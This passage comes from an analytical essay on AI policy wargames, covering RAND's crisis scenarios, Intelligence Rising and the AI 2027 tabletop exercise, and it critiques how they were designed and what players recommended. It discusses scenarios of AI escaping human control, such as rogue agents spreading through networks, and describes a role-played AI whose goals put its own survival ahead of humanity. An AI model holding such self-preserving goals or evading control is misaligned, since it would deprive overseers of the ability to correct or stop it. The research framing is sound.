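| Two Moonshots | Match people at most tasks, if its developer is right | China races for AGI, then an American company claims to have it | 6 | Total not given | Quick checks of technical claims, a framework for dealing with AI companies |
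| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | Displace large numbers of workers | Economic and social disruption | 26 together | Usually 10–16 per run | Labour-market monitoring, emergency fiscal tools, independent evaluation |
| Societal Warfare | Displace workers, though its exact abilities are unclear | China exploits anger about AI, then attackers strike AI infrastructure | 7 | Total not given | Fast attribution, public trust, federal-state coordination |
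| Robot Insurgency | Spread through the world's networks without human direction | A worldwide cyberattack | 4 | 50 | Targeted shutdowns, fast attribution, a back channel to China |

Some of these positions are debatable. The danger in Societal Warfare comes from how people react to AI, and the AI could be weaker than the one in Two Moonshots. The scenarios also differ in who the adversary is, who played and whether anyone has died, so capability alone can't explain why players wanted different things.

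### Misuse close to today's AI

The FlowGPT players were senior policymakers, so these sessions are better evidence of what governments think than exercises played mostly by analysts. Between 45 and 60 players took the roles of cabinet members across the three sessions. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The designers drew on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks.

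Players had trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis. Criminals attack computers every day, and an AI that speeds up these attacks makes a familiar problem gradually worse. Shamir and colleagues report that players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. The players therefore wanted governments to agree in advance on what turns an AI incident into a national crisis. A government might, for instance, decide that ministers must meet if attackers disable three hospitals on the same day. This rule would settle the argument early, but criminals who stayed just below the threshold could do a lot of damage before ministers met.

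The players' second difficulty was political, because the fictional state had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a strategic asset. The government also had no trustworthy way to evaluate the model, and relied on voluntary, possibly biased risk assessments from the developer. Players asked for independent technical capacity and for regular, structured information from developers. They thought public funding and procurement could provide leverage. For example, a ministry could withhold the next instalment of a grant until it had seen the developer's test results.

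This leverage disappears in the second turn, when the open-weight rival arrives. The rival's developer may never have applied for a grant, and even a cooperative developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Players could still protect likely targets, but national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed the country's infrastructure was, so nobody knew which systems to protect first. Players asked for systematic reviews of cyberdefences. Of all their requests, this may be the safest investment, since a review done beforehand would help in both turns, whoever built the model.

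Players also disagreed about how widely to share threat intelligence. A small group of trusted allies can keep a secret, but a wider warning, perhaps even to potential adversaries, could protect more targets. Players found international negotiations too slow to start during the crisis and wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly. In public communication, they preferred giving specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk over issuing a general warning or staying silent.

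The players also saw an opportunity in the crisis, because it brought attention and money that could support lasting preparations. Executives at AI companies are reportedly planning for the same period after a disaster, when they hope to influence new laws. If a government waits until then to write its own proposals, the companies may already have finished theirs.

The question of thresholds probably depends on AI capability, because when an AI only increases the rate of ordinary crime, there is no obvious moment for ministers to meet. The political difficulty comes instead from the designers' decision to make the developer a national champion. If the same model had come from a foreign company, restricting it would have been politically easier, but ministers would also have had less influence over its developer.

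### A leap in one field

In Cyber Surprise, American intelligence learns that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which automates software engineering, including analyzing code and fixing its flaws. As China starts using the system, American agencies begin losing their long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers severe disruption as a typhoon approaches. The evidence suggests Beijing is responsible, but the attacker could also be an AI outside its operators' control or a third party exploiting the confusion.

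The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* reports that players in the six sessions, held in 2025, were strikingly willing to escalate. Many wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared. Some suggested intelligence operations to obtain the model. Several described the decision as "use-it-or-lose-it" because they feared a lasting change in the balance of power.

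This pressure depends a lot on how fast LING MAO closes the holes. Suppose American agencies have 100 ways into Chinese networks and lose 10% of those remaining each day. They would have about 48 left after a week and 4 after a month, so if they spent that month finding out what LING MAO can do, they would lose nearly all their access. At a loss of 1% a day, they would still have 74 after a month, and a cautious official could argue for waiting. A designer might therefore turn an aggressive group into a patient one by changing only this rate, without changing China's intentions.

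The players' willingness to escalate should be interpreted cautiously. The newsletter article is a commentator's summary of RAND's results, and it refers to "many" and "several" players without giving counts. Sabotage also has fewer consequences in a RAND exercise than in real life, because nobody plays China and the players only have to discuss retaliation, not deal with it.

Players felt they knew too little about the Chinese system and about how far comparable American models had progressed. The second gap should be easier to fill, since American companies are subject to US law. Players also wanted playbooks for protecting infrastructure, managing economic disruption and coordinating with allies.

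In Viral Uplift, AI also leaps ahead in one field. The scenario opens when someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, which causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The 119 players, about 12 in each of the ten runs, included senior officials, analysts and subject specialists.

Shenk and colleagues found that players' advice consistently depended on their answers to a few disputed questions. One was whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. Intelligence agencies can concentrate on known programmes if AI mainly speeds up the work of people who could already make such weapons, but that is not enough if AI creates new kinds of threat. Two players could therefore agree about the virus and the death toll and still want different policies.

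Players also debated where to set the thresholds for escalation and deterrence. The accident makes this harder, because a threat to retaliate can discourage an attack but does little to prevent a laboratory mistake. A government that threatened to punish accidental releases might even encourage the laboratory to hide one. Players also disagreed about how to balance security against scientific and commercial progress, since restrictions on AI models could slow down work on treatments.

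The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Surveillance is useful in any pandemic, including a natural one, so a government could invest in it without deciding whether AI is a multiplier or a game changer. The request is sensible for that reason, but it is also weak evidence about how AI changes what governments need. The AI-specific part would be an ability to recognise a virus unlike any that laboratories have seen.

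Cyber Surprise and Viral Uplift both give AI an exceptional ability in one field. Many players in Cyber Surprise wanted to sabotage a rival, but players in Viral Uplift put early warning first. The difference most likely comes from the scenarios' stories. Cyber Surprise gives players a rival and an opportunity that is about to expire, while Viral Uplift gives them a pandemic already under way. If RAND rewrote Viral Uplift so that a rival state was about to complete a weapon, some of the same players might well propose sabotage.

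### AGI claimed but unverified

Two Moonshots moves from a known ability to a disputed one. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company claims to have crossed the AGI threshold and asks for direct government support. The players have to judge both the company's claim and the assumption behind the Chinese deadline, that AGI is possible within 12 months.

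In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had to act. Those estimates depended on what the players meant by AGI. A player who thinks of AGI as matching an ordinary skilled worker might expect companies to spend years learning to use it. A player who expects AGI to outperform nearly every scientist might worry that its owner will use it to build something better within months. Both could accept the company's test results and still disagree about whether the president has to decide immediately.

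It also mattered whether players believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who believed this favoured a more aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. The belief also affected how seriously players considered options that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this belief matters so much. Let *q* be the probability that being first brings a lasting advantage, and let that advantage be worth 100 points. Suppose an aggressive policy raises America's chance of being first by 20 percentage points and costs 10 points in lost stability. The policy is worthwhile if

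0.2 × 100 × q > 10, or q > 0.5

A player who puts *q* at 70% expects the policy to gain 14 points and lose 10, and so supports it, while a player who puts *q* at 30% expects it to gain only 6 for the same loss, and opposes it. They agree about China, the company and the size of the loss, so further briefing on those subjects would not resolve their disagreement.

Players also disagreed because they feared different things. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed America up. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. This disagreement is about values as well as facts, so even a perfect test of the company's model would not resolve it.

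Many players wanted to know what was holding AI companies back. They often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. These ideas follow from a scenario in which a company asks for help. A group whose scenario featured only the Chinese programme might have said less about helping companies.

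Girven lists four themes from the six runs: credible technical verification, ways to work with AI companies and expand that work as the technology develops, rapid analysis of AI threats, and the ability to act quickly. Players also wanted the government to be able to quickly assess whether AGI gives a lasting first-mover advantage. That may be impossible, because although engineers can test what a model does, how long its owner stays ahead depends on what rivals later discover, copy or steal. A government could prepare competing estimates before a crisis, but it should not expect an office of specialists to produce the answer during one.

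Two Moonshots is therefore more useful for finding the assumptions behind advice than for choosing a policy. The designers could ask players to write down their definition of AGI and their value of *q* before the discussion. Analysts could then check whether these answers predict the players' recommendations, and whether anyone changes them when colleagues object.

### Effects across society

Players in the economic games discussed what happens to jobs and taxes, and did not have to establish whether a company had reached AGI. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) combines 26 runs of the Economic Crisis scenario and the Business and Civil Society scenario, held between April 2025 and May 2026. The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia and included former officials, business and civil-society leaders, AI policy experts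 and think-tank researchers.

In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers faster than retraining programmes or unemployment systems could respond. They also thought the American tax system was poorly suited to an economy in which productivity grows but employment doesn't, because income tax revenue would shrink while demand for public spending rose.

In an invented example, an economy produces 100 units a year, of which 60 are wages taxed at 30% and 40 are profits taxed at 20%, so the government collects 18 + 8 = 26. AI then raises output to 120, but wages fall to 30 and profits rise to 90, so the government collects 9 + 18 = 27. The country is richer, but revenue has barely changed, and replacing half of the lost wages would cost another 15. If companies also move 30 units of profit to where the government can't tax it, revenue falls to 21.

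The example shows why players wanted international coordination on AI taxes and trade measures. It also shows that the fiscal crisis isn't inevitable, because a government that can tax profits effectively has far more room to respond. Players feared that a few AI companies could resist oversight, capture political processes and concentrate wealth. Such companies might also be able to block the taxes.

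Players asked for real-time labour market monitoring, and for emergency fiscal tools that governments would authorise in advance and activate once job displacement passed a threshold. They also suggested pilot programmes for shorter working weeks, universal basic income, national service and more paid care work. Pilots are a good use of the time before a crisis, although a trial in one town can't show how prices or wages would change if a whole country adopted the policy.

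Monitoring would be useful whether or not AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If adoption takes decades, monitoring will show this, and the emergency payments will never have to start. The games give less support for large permanent programmes, because the scenarios assumed economic disruption from the start.

Players found no easy answer to competition with China, because adopting AI faster might worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could weaken the United States' economic and geopolitical position. They wanted the government to evaluate advanced AI systems itself instead of relying on laboratories' own reports. They also asked for playbooks for dealing with dominant firms, with measures ranging from information sharing to emergency intervention.

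In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026), the same anger about lost jobs becomes a security problem. China runs a campaign that exploits American grievances about AI's effects on employment and safety, and the crisis then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the Principals Committee in seven runs between June 2025 and April 2026.

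The players struggled to distinguish between protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack quickly enough to decide on a response. They thought conventional diplomatic, economic and cyber measures might be too weak or slow. They wanted faster attribution, less conventional ways to respond, and partnerships with AI developers and online platforms in place before a crisis. They also asked for joint attribution with allies, and for officials to decide in advance who leads when a campaign crosses state lines.

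RAND reports that hostile messages succeeded because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. That may be true of real influence campaigns, but an exercise can't establish it. The designers decided that the campaign would work, so the players could only suggest why. Researchers would have to show actual messages to members of the public to find out whether trust makes the difference.

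The request for public trust still makes sense because the grievances in the scenario may be real. If people are losing their jobs, exposing the Chinese accounts that discuss the losses won't help them find work. Players proposed remedies including retraining, community support, public education about AI and credible safety commitments from companies. An official who blamed all the anger on Beijing could make it worse by treating ordinary protesters as foreign agents, and a future version of the game could include that mistake.

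Players also noticed serious gaps between federal agencies and state or local officials, who may face such a campaign first. The exercise's format may have exaggerated the problem, because the Principals Committee consists of federal officials and no governor was present to say what the states already had in place.

### AI beyond human control

Another set of 26 RAND games, held between June 2025 and February 2026, covers the possible collapse of technical control, economic stability and social legitimacy. The five scenarios were Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, Remote Control, European Energy, and one about the geopolitics of energy in Korea. The abstract does not describe the plot of Remote Control or break down the players' requests by scenario.

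Business and Civil Society therefore contributes to two of RAND's syntheses, one on the economy and one that includes technical control. This may be reasonable, since a crisis can involve both. But a request that appears in both syntheses is not necessarily two independent results, because it may have come from some of the same people in the same room.

The clearest published results for AI that nobody controls still come from Robot Insurgency, where players wanted ways to shut down or counterattack the agents and to coordinate with China. In Cyber Surprise, where an uncontrolled AI is only one of the suspects, many players discussed sabotaging China's system. Every group in Robot Insurgency, by contrast, wanted China's cooperation once it knew that the agents were acting alone. Sabotaging Chinese AI at the first sign of danger could destroy the relationship a government would need if a rogue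 system turned out to be the cause.

RAND has also combined findings from 17 games, held between October 2025 and February 2026, that took place in Europe or had European scenarios. The abstract describes the games as identifying issues, response capabilities and playbooks for Europe, but does not compare the results with those of the American games. The best available evidence of a difference comes from FlowGPT, whose officials concentrated on dealing with a developer, sharing intelligence and protecting infrastructure. The published summary mentions no plans to attack a rival's AI or win a race to AGI.

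Europe's position may partly explain this. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a policy study rather than an account of exercises, argues that Europe knows too little about progress at the frontier of AI and has limited leverage over the companies and suppliers. Officials with few ways to influence a foreign developer have good reason to ask for information and quick international arrangements. But the American groups played different scenarios, so these results don't show whether Europeans would also have favoured sabotage in Cyber Surprise. Running FlowGPT in Washington and Cyber Surprise in Berlin would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

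The overlaps also mean that adding up the reports doesn't give the total number of games. The scenarios in the opening table account for 62 runs, and adding the 26 games on technical control and the 17 European games gives 105. But Business and Civil Society appears in two of the syntheses, Cyber Surprise appears in one and also has its own report, and some European games may be counted more than once. The total is at least 65, which is the 62 runs plus one game each of European Energy, the Korean scenario and Remote Control. It is at most 104, because at least one Business and Civil Society game is almost certainly counted twice.

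RAND says it has run hundreds of simulations, so the published findings probably cover at most half of them. The other games may have produced similar requests, but they may also include groups that had little to say or scenarios that failed. Leaving those out would make the series look more consistent than it was.

### Which requests recur

The table below sorts the requests by subject to show which ones appear with very different kinds of AI and which belong to a particular crisis. It includes Robot Insurgency and treats the two economic scenarios as one. It covers only the main published findings, so players may also have raised a subject in scenarios not listed for it.

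| Request | Where it appears |
| --- | --- |
| A better government understanding of what AI systems can do | All seven, in some form |
| Prepared ways of working with AI companies or putting pressure on them | FlowGPT, Two Moonshots, the economic games, Societal Warfare |
| International arrangements made before the crisis | FlowGPT, Cyber Surprise, the economic games, Societal Warfare, Robot Insurgency |
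| Faster ways to find the culprit | Societal Warfare and Robot Insurgency, with the same difficulty unresolved in Cyber Surprise |
| Agreed triggers for emergency action | FlowGPT, the economic games |
| Biological surveillance | Viral Uplift |
| Capital, energy and data for AI companies | Two Moonshots |
| New forms of income support | The economic games |
| Targeted shutdown of robots and vehicles | Robot Insurgency |

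The first request, for "technical capacity", covers several different jobs, so the label makes players seem more united than they are. In FlowGPT, ministers need to know how dangerous a model is before they restrict it. Officials in Two Moonshots need to check whether a company has reached AGI, and those in Cyber Surprise want to know what a foreign system can do but can't test it. A domestic testing agency could help with the first two, but spies would have to do most of the third.

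Players asked for triggers for action in two scenarios that are far apart in the opening table, one about cyberattacks by criminals and the other about job losses. These harms have little in common except that both can build up gradually. Players in Robot Insurgency did not need a rule to recognize that an attack that killed 26 people was a crisis. The request for triggers therefore seems to depend more on how suddenly the harm arrives than on how capable the AI is.

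Attribution follows a similar pattern. It causes difficulty in three scenarios that contain very different AI systems but whose designers all left the source of the attack unclear. It is not among the main requests in FlowGPT, where players know that criminals are responsible, or in Two Moonshots, where they know both the country and the company.

Players' advice about China also depends on the role the designers give it. In Cyber Surprise, China has the more powerful system, and many players want to sabotage it. In Two Moonshots, China is a rival, and some players want to outrun it while others want to reach an understanding with it. In Robot Insurgency, once players learn that nobody controls the agents, they see China as a necessary partner. A government should therefore be careful about using any one of these exercises to guide its overall China policy on AI.

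Some requests do seem tied to what the AI can do. New forms of income support make sense if AI displaces people permanently, but would be an odd response to FlowGPT. A government needs a way to counterattack an AI only when there is no operator it can order to stop. Even these requests depend on the AI's effects, not on its capability alone. A very capable AI would create no need for a counterattack if it stayed under its owner's control, or for income support if it displaced nobody.

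### A robust need or a shared format?

Governments might reasonably prioritize something that players ask for in seven different crises, but the similar requests may partly reflect how the exercises were run and analyzed. Most of the players took the role of senior government officials, staff gave them options, and they had two hours. RAND's analysts then looked for issues, capabilities and playbooks, so it is unsurprising that the reports contain all three. Gregory Smith helped write the reports on Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift, Robot Insurgency, Societal Warfare and the economic games. This continuity makes the reports easier to compare, but the same analysts are also more likely to notice the same themes.

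The way RAND processes its notes may add to the effect. In the economic and Societal Warfare games, notetakers filled in a standard template. RAND then used an internal AI tool to synthesise the findings from the economic games, and reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. This is a practical way to handle 26 sets of notes, but a synthesis that looks for common themes may give little space to an observation that one player made once, even if it was the best idea in the series. Publishing a few complete sets of notes would let outsiders check what the synthesis left out.

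A rough calculation shows how much recurrence should change a reader's mind. Suppose that a real need would lead players to request something in 95% of scenarios. Suppose too that the format alone would produce the request in 80% of scenarios, whether or not it was useful. The chance of seeing it in all seven is

real need: 0.95 to the power of 7, or about 70%

format alone: 0.8 to the power of 7, or about 21%

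Seeing the request seven times is about 3.3 times as likely if the need is real than if the exercise format alone produces it. This is some evidence, but not enough to persuade a determined sceptic. The calculation also treats the scenarios as independent, but they share authors and methods, so the evidence is weaker than that. If the format alone would produce the request only 30% of the time, seeing it seven times would be very strong evidence. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how often people make the same request in exercises that have nothing to do with AI.

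One comparison suggests that players would often make the more general requests in exercises that don't involve AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Examining Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity and Resilience* describes a tabletop exercise about attacks by other countries. Its main recommendations include better information sharing and more national capacity to respond to incidents, and none of them mentions AI. Officials who want better information flows during an AI crisis may be describing a problem they have in every crisis. Fixing it would still help, but they would not need an AI exercise to discover it.

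Requests for independent evaluation of AI models are harder to dismiss in this way, because players in an ordinary cyber exercise would have no reason to make them. FlowGPT also provides a partly independent check. Its report shares no authors with the American reports, and its players were policymakers from three European countries, but they too wanted the government to be able to judge a model without relying on its developer. However, FlowGPT uses RAND's method, and its fictional government starts without any reliable way to evaluate the model, which probably prompts players to ask for one.

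International coordination also ranked near the top in Mengesha and colleagues' ratings. No players took part in those ratings, so a two-hour discussion can't explain the result. However, analysts worried about AI may share assumptions with the people who design and play RAND's exercises.

Other kinds of study can also show what the exercises leave out. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) and the techniques used to build the model. It also recommends that governments and developers encourage strong safety cultures and design security into systems from the start. These measures mostly aim to prevent incidents, and they are much less prominent among players' requests. Players who start in the middle of an emergency have good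 reason to ask for a shutdown tool first. A government that based its whole programme on the exercises could be well equipped to respond to accidents but lack the security that would have prevented some of them.

Simply running more games in the same format won't settle which requests are real needs. Researchers could keep the format fixed and deliberately vary the AI, or give the same crisis to groups using a different method. Governments could also test the most common request directly by giving their own specialists a week to work out what an unfamiliar model can do, then comparing the specialists' report with the developer's. If the two reports agree, ministers may already have more of this capability than the players assumed. If the specialists miss something serious, the government will know what to fix before ministers have to rely on them.

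## Exercises in which the AI improves during play

In RAND's Day After exercises, the designers decide what the AI can do, and players can't change it. In other exercises, the AI improves from turn to turn, and players can speed up, slow down or redirect its development. Someone playing an AI company might move staff from safety research to building a more powerful model. Someone playing a government might respond by banning that model, funding it or stealing it.

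This kind of exercise needs a progress rule, which determines when the AI reaches the next level. It also needs rules for how a better AI changes budgets, jobs or armies in the next turn. Finally, it needs adjudication to decide whether a team's actions, such as trying to steal a model, succeed.

### How the progress rule sets the time to negotiate

AI that helps with AI research can make the next AI arrive sooner. The research speed-up is how many times faster research goes with AI help than without it. A hypothetical rule illustrates how much depends on this number.

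Suppose an exercise has four levels and starts at level 1. Unaided researchers need 12 months to move up one level, and each level gained multiplies the speed of research by *s*. The time to level 4, in months, is

12 + 12/s + 12/s²

If *s* is 2, the three steps take 12, 6 and 3 months, and the AI reaches level 4 after 21 months. Suppose also that each 30-minute round covers three months, so that a month in the story takes ten minutes to play. If the players begin serious negotiations only when the AI reaches level 3, the last column of the table shows how long they have.

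| Speed-up per level | AI reaches level 3 | AI reaches level 4 | Time between them | Playing time to negotiate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | Month 20 | Month 25.3 | 5.3 months | 53 minutes |
| 2 | Month 18 | Month 21 | 3 months | 30 minutes |
| 2.5 | Month 16.8 | Month 18.7 | 1.9 months | 19 minutes |
| 3 | Month 16 | Month 17.3 | 1.3 months | 13 minutes |

Raising the speed-up from 2 to 2.5 brings level 4 forward by only 11%, but it cuts the time to negotiate by more than a third. A group that fails to draft a treaty in 19 minutes might have succeeded in 30. An observer could easily attribute the failure to the difficulty of diplomacy when much of it came from the designer's choice of speed-up.

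The rule also affects how much time a slowdown gains. If the players agree at level 3 to halve the pace of research, they gain three months when *s* is 2 but only 1.3 months when *s* is 3. Halving the pace from the start of the game until level 2 would gain them 12 months in either case. Under a rule like this, early action will nearly always look wiser than late action, whoever is playing.

Designers should also decide which parts of research the AI speeds up. Suppose it makes four fifths of the work ten times faster, but the remaining fifth, such as waiting for chips or for long experiments to finish, takes as long as before. Research as a whole is then about 3.6 times faster (1 divided by 0.2 + 0.08). Even if the AI did its four fifths instantly, research would be only five times faster, so a designer who wants a speed-up of 50 has to explain how the waiting also became shorter.

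### Intelligence Rising: levels, resources and dice

Intelligence Rising uses dice to determine AI progress. It grew out of a free-form exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 early events with 3 to 70 participants each. Players in the free-form games chose their own roles and could try anything. They were told to be realistic but not too cautious, so about one action in ten should be something they thought had a 10% chance of happening in reality.

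The facilitator decided what happened next, sometimes using a random number. In one game, three players acting as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU reached 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, reports that somebody had built AGI, and China about to settle 10,000 people on Mars. Another facilitator would presumably have produced a different outcome, so Avin and colleagues wrote rules for the part of the game they most wanted to study, the race to develop AI.

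The structured game has four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country. Each team has a supply of AI "talent", which in the later version stands for researchers, data and computing power. Every turn, the team assigns its talent to basic research or products, openly or in secret. In the 2020 rules, each unit of talent earns one die. According to an undated player briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a 5 or 6 counts as a success.

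If one success is enough, a team rolling *n* dice succeeds with a probability of

1 − (2/3)^n

Three dice give it a 70% chance and four give it 80%. In the briefing's example of a research success, a team that develops a general language model gains one more unit of talent. Each advance can therefore make the next one more likely, a simple form of research speed-up. Teams can also gain talent by recruiting each other's researchers.

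Avin and colleagues found that a large choice of technologies could overwhelm players, who then picked at random or settled for whatever looked good enough. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the game, whose technology tree has only two lanes and four levels. One lane covers language and understanding of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the top level, a team can build either AGI, which in this game means an agent pursuing goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a broad collection of AI services. The designers call both "radically transformative AI". *Intelligence Rising*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, defines this as AI that could bring practically irreversible change to most important aspects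 of life.

Each team has scores for its budget and its military ("hard"), diplomatic ("soft") and cyber power. New technologies change these scores. In the briefing's examples, a product that continues a user's text adds one point to the budget, and automated propaganda adds one to soft power. Advances can also bring "concerns", harmful side effects that remain until a team uses an action to address them. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and typically falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, and everybody loses if it reaches 0.

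Besides assigning talent, each team takes two actions per round and must make at least one of them public. All the teams commit to their actions before they learn what the others have done. A game lasts four to six rounds of about half an hour each. Two rounds represent four years, so the American team faces an election every second round and a whole game covers roughly 8 to 12 years.

The facilitator uses both dice and judgement to decide the results. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 players, including former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Rules can't cover every such move in advance, so the facilitator's understanding of world politics influences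 the story throughout.

A team wins by developing transformative AI safely, or by leading in one kind of power by three points for a full turn. Everyone loses if someone develops transformative AI without enough safety work. Each team that builds such a system rolls separately for safety, and a single failure leads to a bad ending. If every system had a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of avoiding a failure would be 70% with one builder, 49% with two and 34% with three. A close race therefore raises the risk of a bad ending even without any fighting.

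### What the facilitators learned from 43 games

Three people facilitated the 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which came to almost 200 hours. All three also helped design the game and wrote the 2025 article with a fourth author, Alexander Saeri. Facilitators could record each game on a form, and did for 17 of the 43. They also wrote client reports for about a quarter of the games.

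Saeri gave each of the three facilitators the forms from their own games to refresh their memories. Each then listed separately what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. In a joint session, they sorted the answers into groups, including 12 groups of recurring storylines. Writing separate lists first was a good precaution, but the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years and say their reflections are not independent.

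When research was public, the technology companies almost always raced each other. Often, more than one team reached transformative AI on the final turn. In "quite a few games", the team or bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it getting there first. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and teams that had neglected security sometimes lost the benefit of a whole game's work in the last few minutes. In about a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's leading chip factories by force, mainly for their computing hardware.

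Players sometimes paused development before reaching transformative AI, and those games often ended better. But no team that was ready to deploy transformative AI delayed because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. This may be the most striking result, because many of the players worked on or were familiar with AI safety. The rules probably contributed, since a team that delayed on the last turn gave up a possible win and had no later turn in which to benefit from waiting. A designer could test this by not telling players which round is the last.

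At least one party usually defected from the few agreements to slow or share AI development. The facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply and indicated how easy cheating would be, given the effort players had put into verification. A defection is likely even when each party usually complies. If each of four parties independently complies 80% of the time, all four will comply only 41% of the time. How often each party defected would therefore be more useful to a treaty designer than the number of agreements that failed.

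Some of the other lessons were partly written into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments usually reacted too slowly, but they also say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. They conclude that nationalising an AI company is easier in China than in the United States, but an American team that tries it has to pass extra checks representing Congress or the courts. Both assumptions may be reasonable, but the games provide little further evidence for them.

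The same is true of the warning that humanity's future was left to a roll of the dice in virtually all of the races they describe. The designers used the dice to represent uncertainty about whether the AI would be safe. Players could improve their position by investing in safety and cooperating, but they typically still had to roll even after a successful agreement.

Behaviour that the rules did not require is better evidence. Players on the Chinese government and company teams spent most turns planning together at one table, although the facilitators had presented them as separate teams and hadn't told them to cooperate. Players acting as the Chinese government also tended to prioritise AI safety, and were typically more predictable than those acting as the American government. The companies generally seemed less responsible than either government. Over the years, the facilitators became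 more willing to accept China winning an AI race, particularly if an agreement protected Western countries' autonomy. But the players came mainly from Europe and North America, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that players' confidence in a role shows that they are portraying it accurately. The games are evidence of how such people imagine Chinese leaders, and learning much more would require running them with Chinese officials.

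Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and eight entirely online. All five conference games were at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually concerned about AI risks. The game gave start-ups no continuing role, although small companies later produced much of the most advanced AI. The three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic background. They would like other teams to build and run games for comparison.

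The games show that many informed players race when the rules offer large rewards for being first. They can't show whether real AI will offer those rewards, because the designers chose to include them. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) therefore went too far in reporting that the project "validates growing alarm among many observers" about runaway competition.

The game's designers also deliberately made AI progress faster than their own median estimates, so that players would consider the possibility. The faster pace also kept the story within a period when world politics would still look familiar, much as RAND does by setting its crises 12 to 18 months ahead. Avin and colleagues stressed this bias to players after every game. By 2025, the designers thought the accelerated timetable had been surprisingly close to reality. They deserve some credit, although progress through the early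 levels does not establish how quickly the last one will arrive.

### The AI Futures Project exercise

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, AI progresses at the pace set out in *AI 2027*, a published forecast, and one of the players acts as the AI. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, took that role in a session with about a dozen people. Other players acted as the US president and a chief of staff, and one represented everyone who works on AI safety. The organisers had chosen each player for a particular role, and a member of the *AI 2027* team facilitated. In some versions, players also represent China, Europe and the leading AI companies.

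Each 30-minute round covers a few months, and the AI becomes more capable each time, including at training its successors. The main milestones come from the forecast, in which AI becomes more useful for AI research than the best human researchers, and the resulting self-improvement leads to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The forecast describes two endings, but players can reach others. They can also change the pace. In one version, an unusually worried American government led an international pause.

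Rounds of equal length work less well when research speeds up greatly. If research is going ten times faster, a three-month round contains two and a half years of research at the old pace. Players might spend the round negotiating limits on an AI that is obsolete before they sign. This could be a realistic lesson about slow institutions, but players still need to know which AI they are discussing. A designer could shorten the later rounds to a few weeks of story time each, so that players can respond to one advance before the next arrives.

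The forecast leaves out most surprises. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extreme risks from AI, calls it "unrealistically smooth" in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025). A hardware breakthrough could speed progress up, but strict regulation or the collapse of civilisation could slow it down by much more. MIRI therefore thinks that loss of control at the end of 2027 is the most likely single scenario, but its median estimate is around 2030 or 2031.

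These two claims are compatible, because some surprise can be likely even if each particular one is unlikely. If ten possible surprises each have an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one is about 65%. An exercise that follows the smooth forecast gives players less time than MIRI's median would. The facilitator could add back some disruption by drawing a random event each round, such as a chip shortage or a new law, with its effect on the pace written down beforehand.

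A dice roll determines the AI's goals. Adler rolled at the start of his session and got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if the two conflicted. In other sessions, the possible goals have included some the AI's makers would approve of, some they wouldn't, and mixtures of the two. Choosing goals at random reflects the view, held by Adler and the *AI 2027* team, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. If the other players don't see the result, they have to judge the AI by its behaviour, as real officials would.

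Organisers still have to choose the odds that the AI has dangerous goals. If four faces of a die stand for dangerous goals, about two thirds of games will begin with a dangerous AI, and the results of the series will probably look alarming. If only one face does, most groups may conclude that trusting the AI was sensible. Organisers who report how often humanity survived should publish these odds next to the result.

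### A person playing something more intelligent than any person

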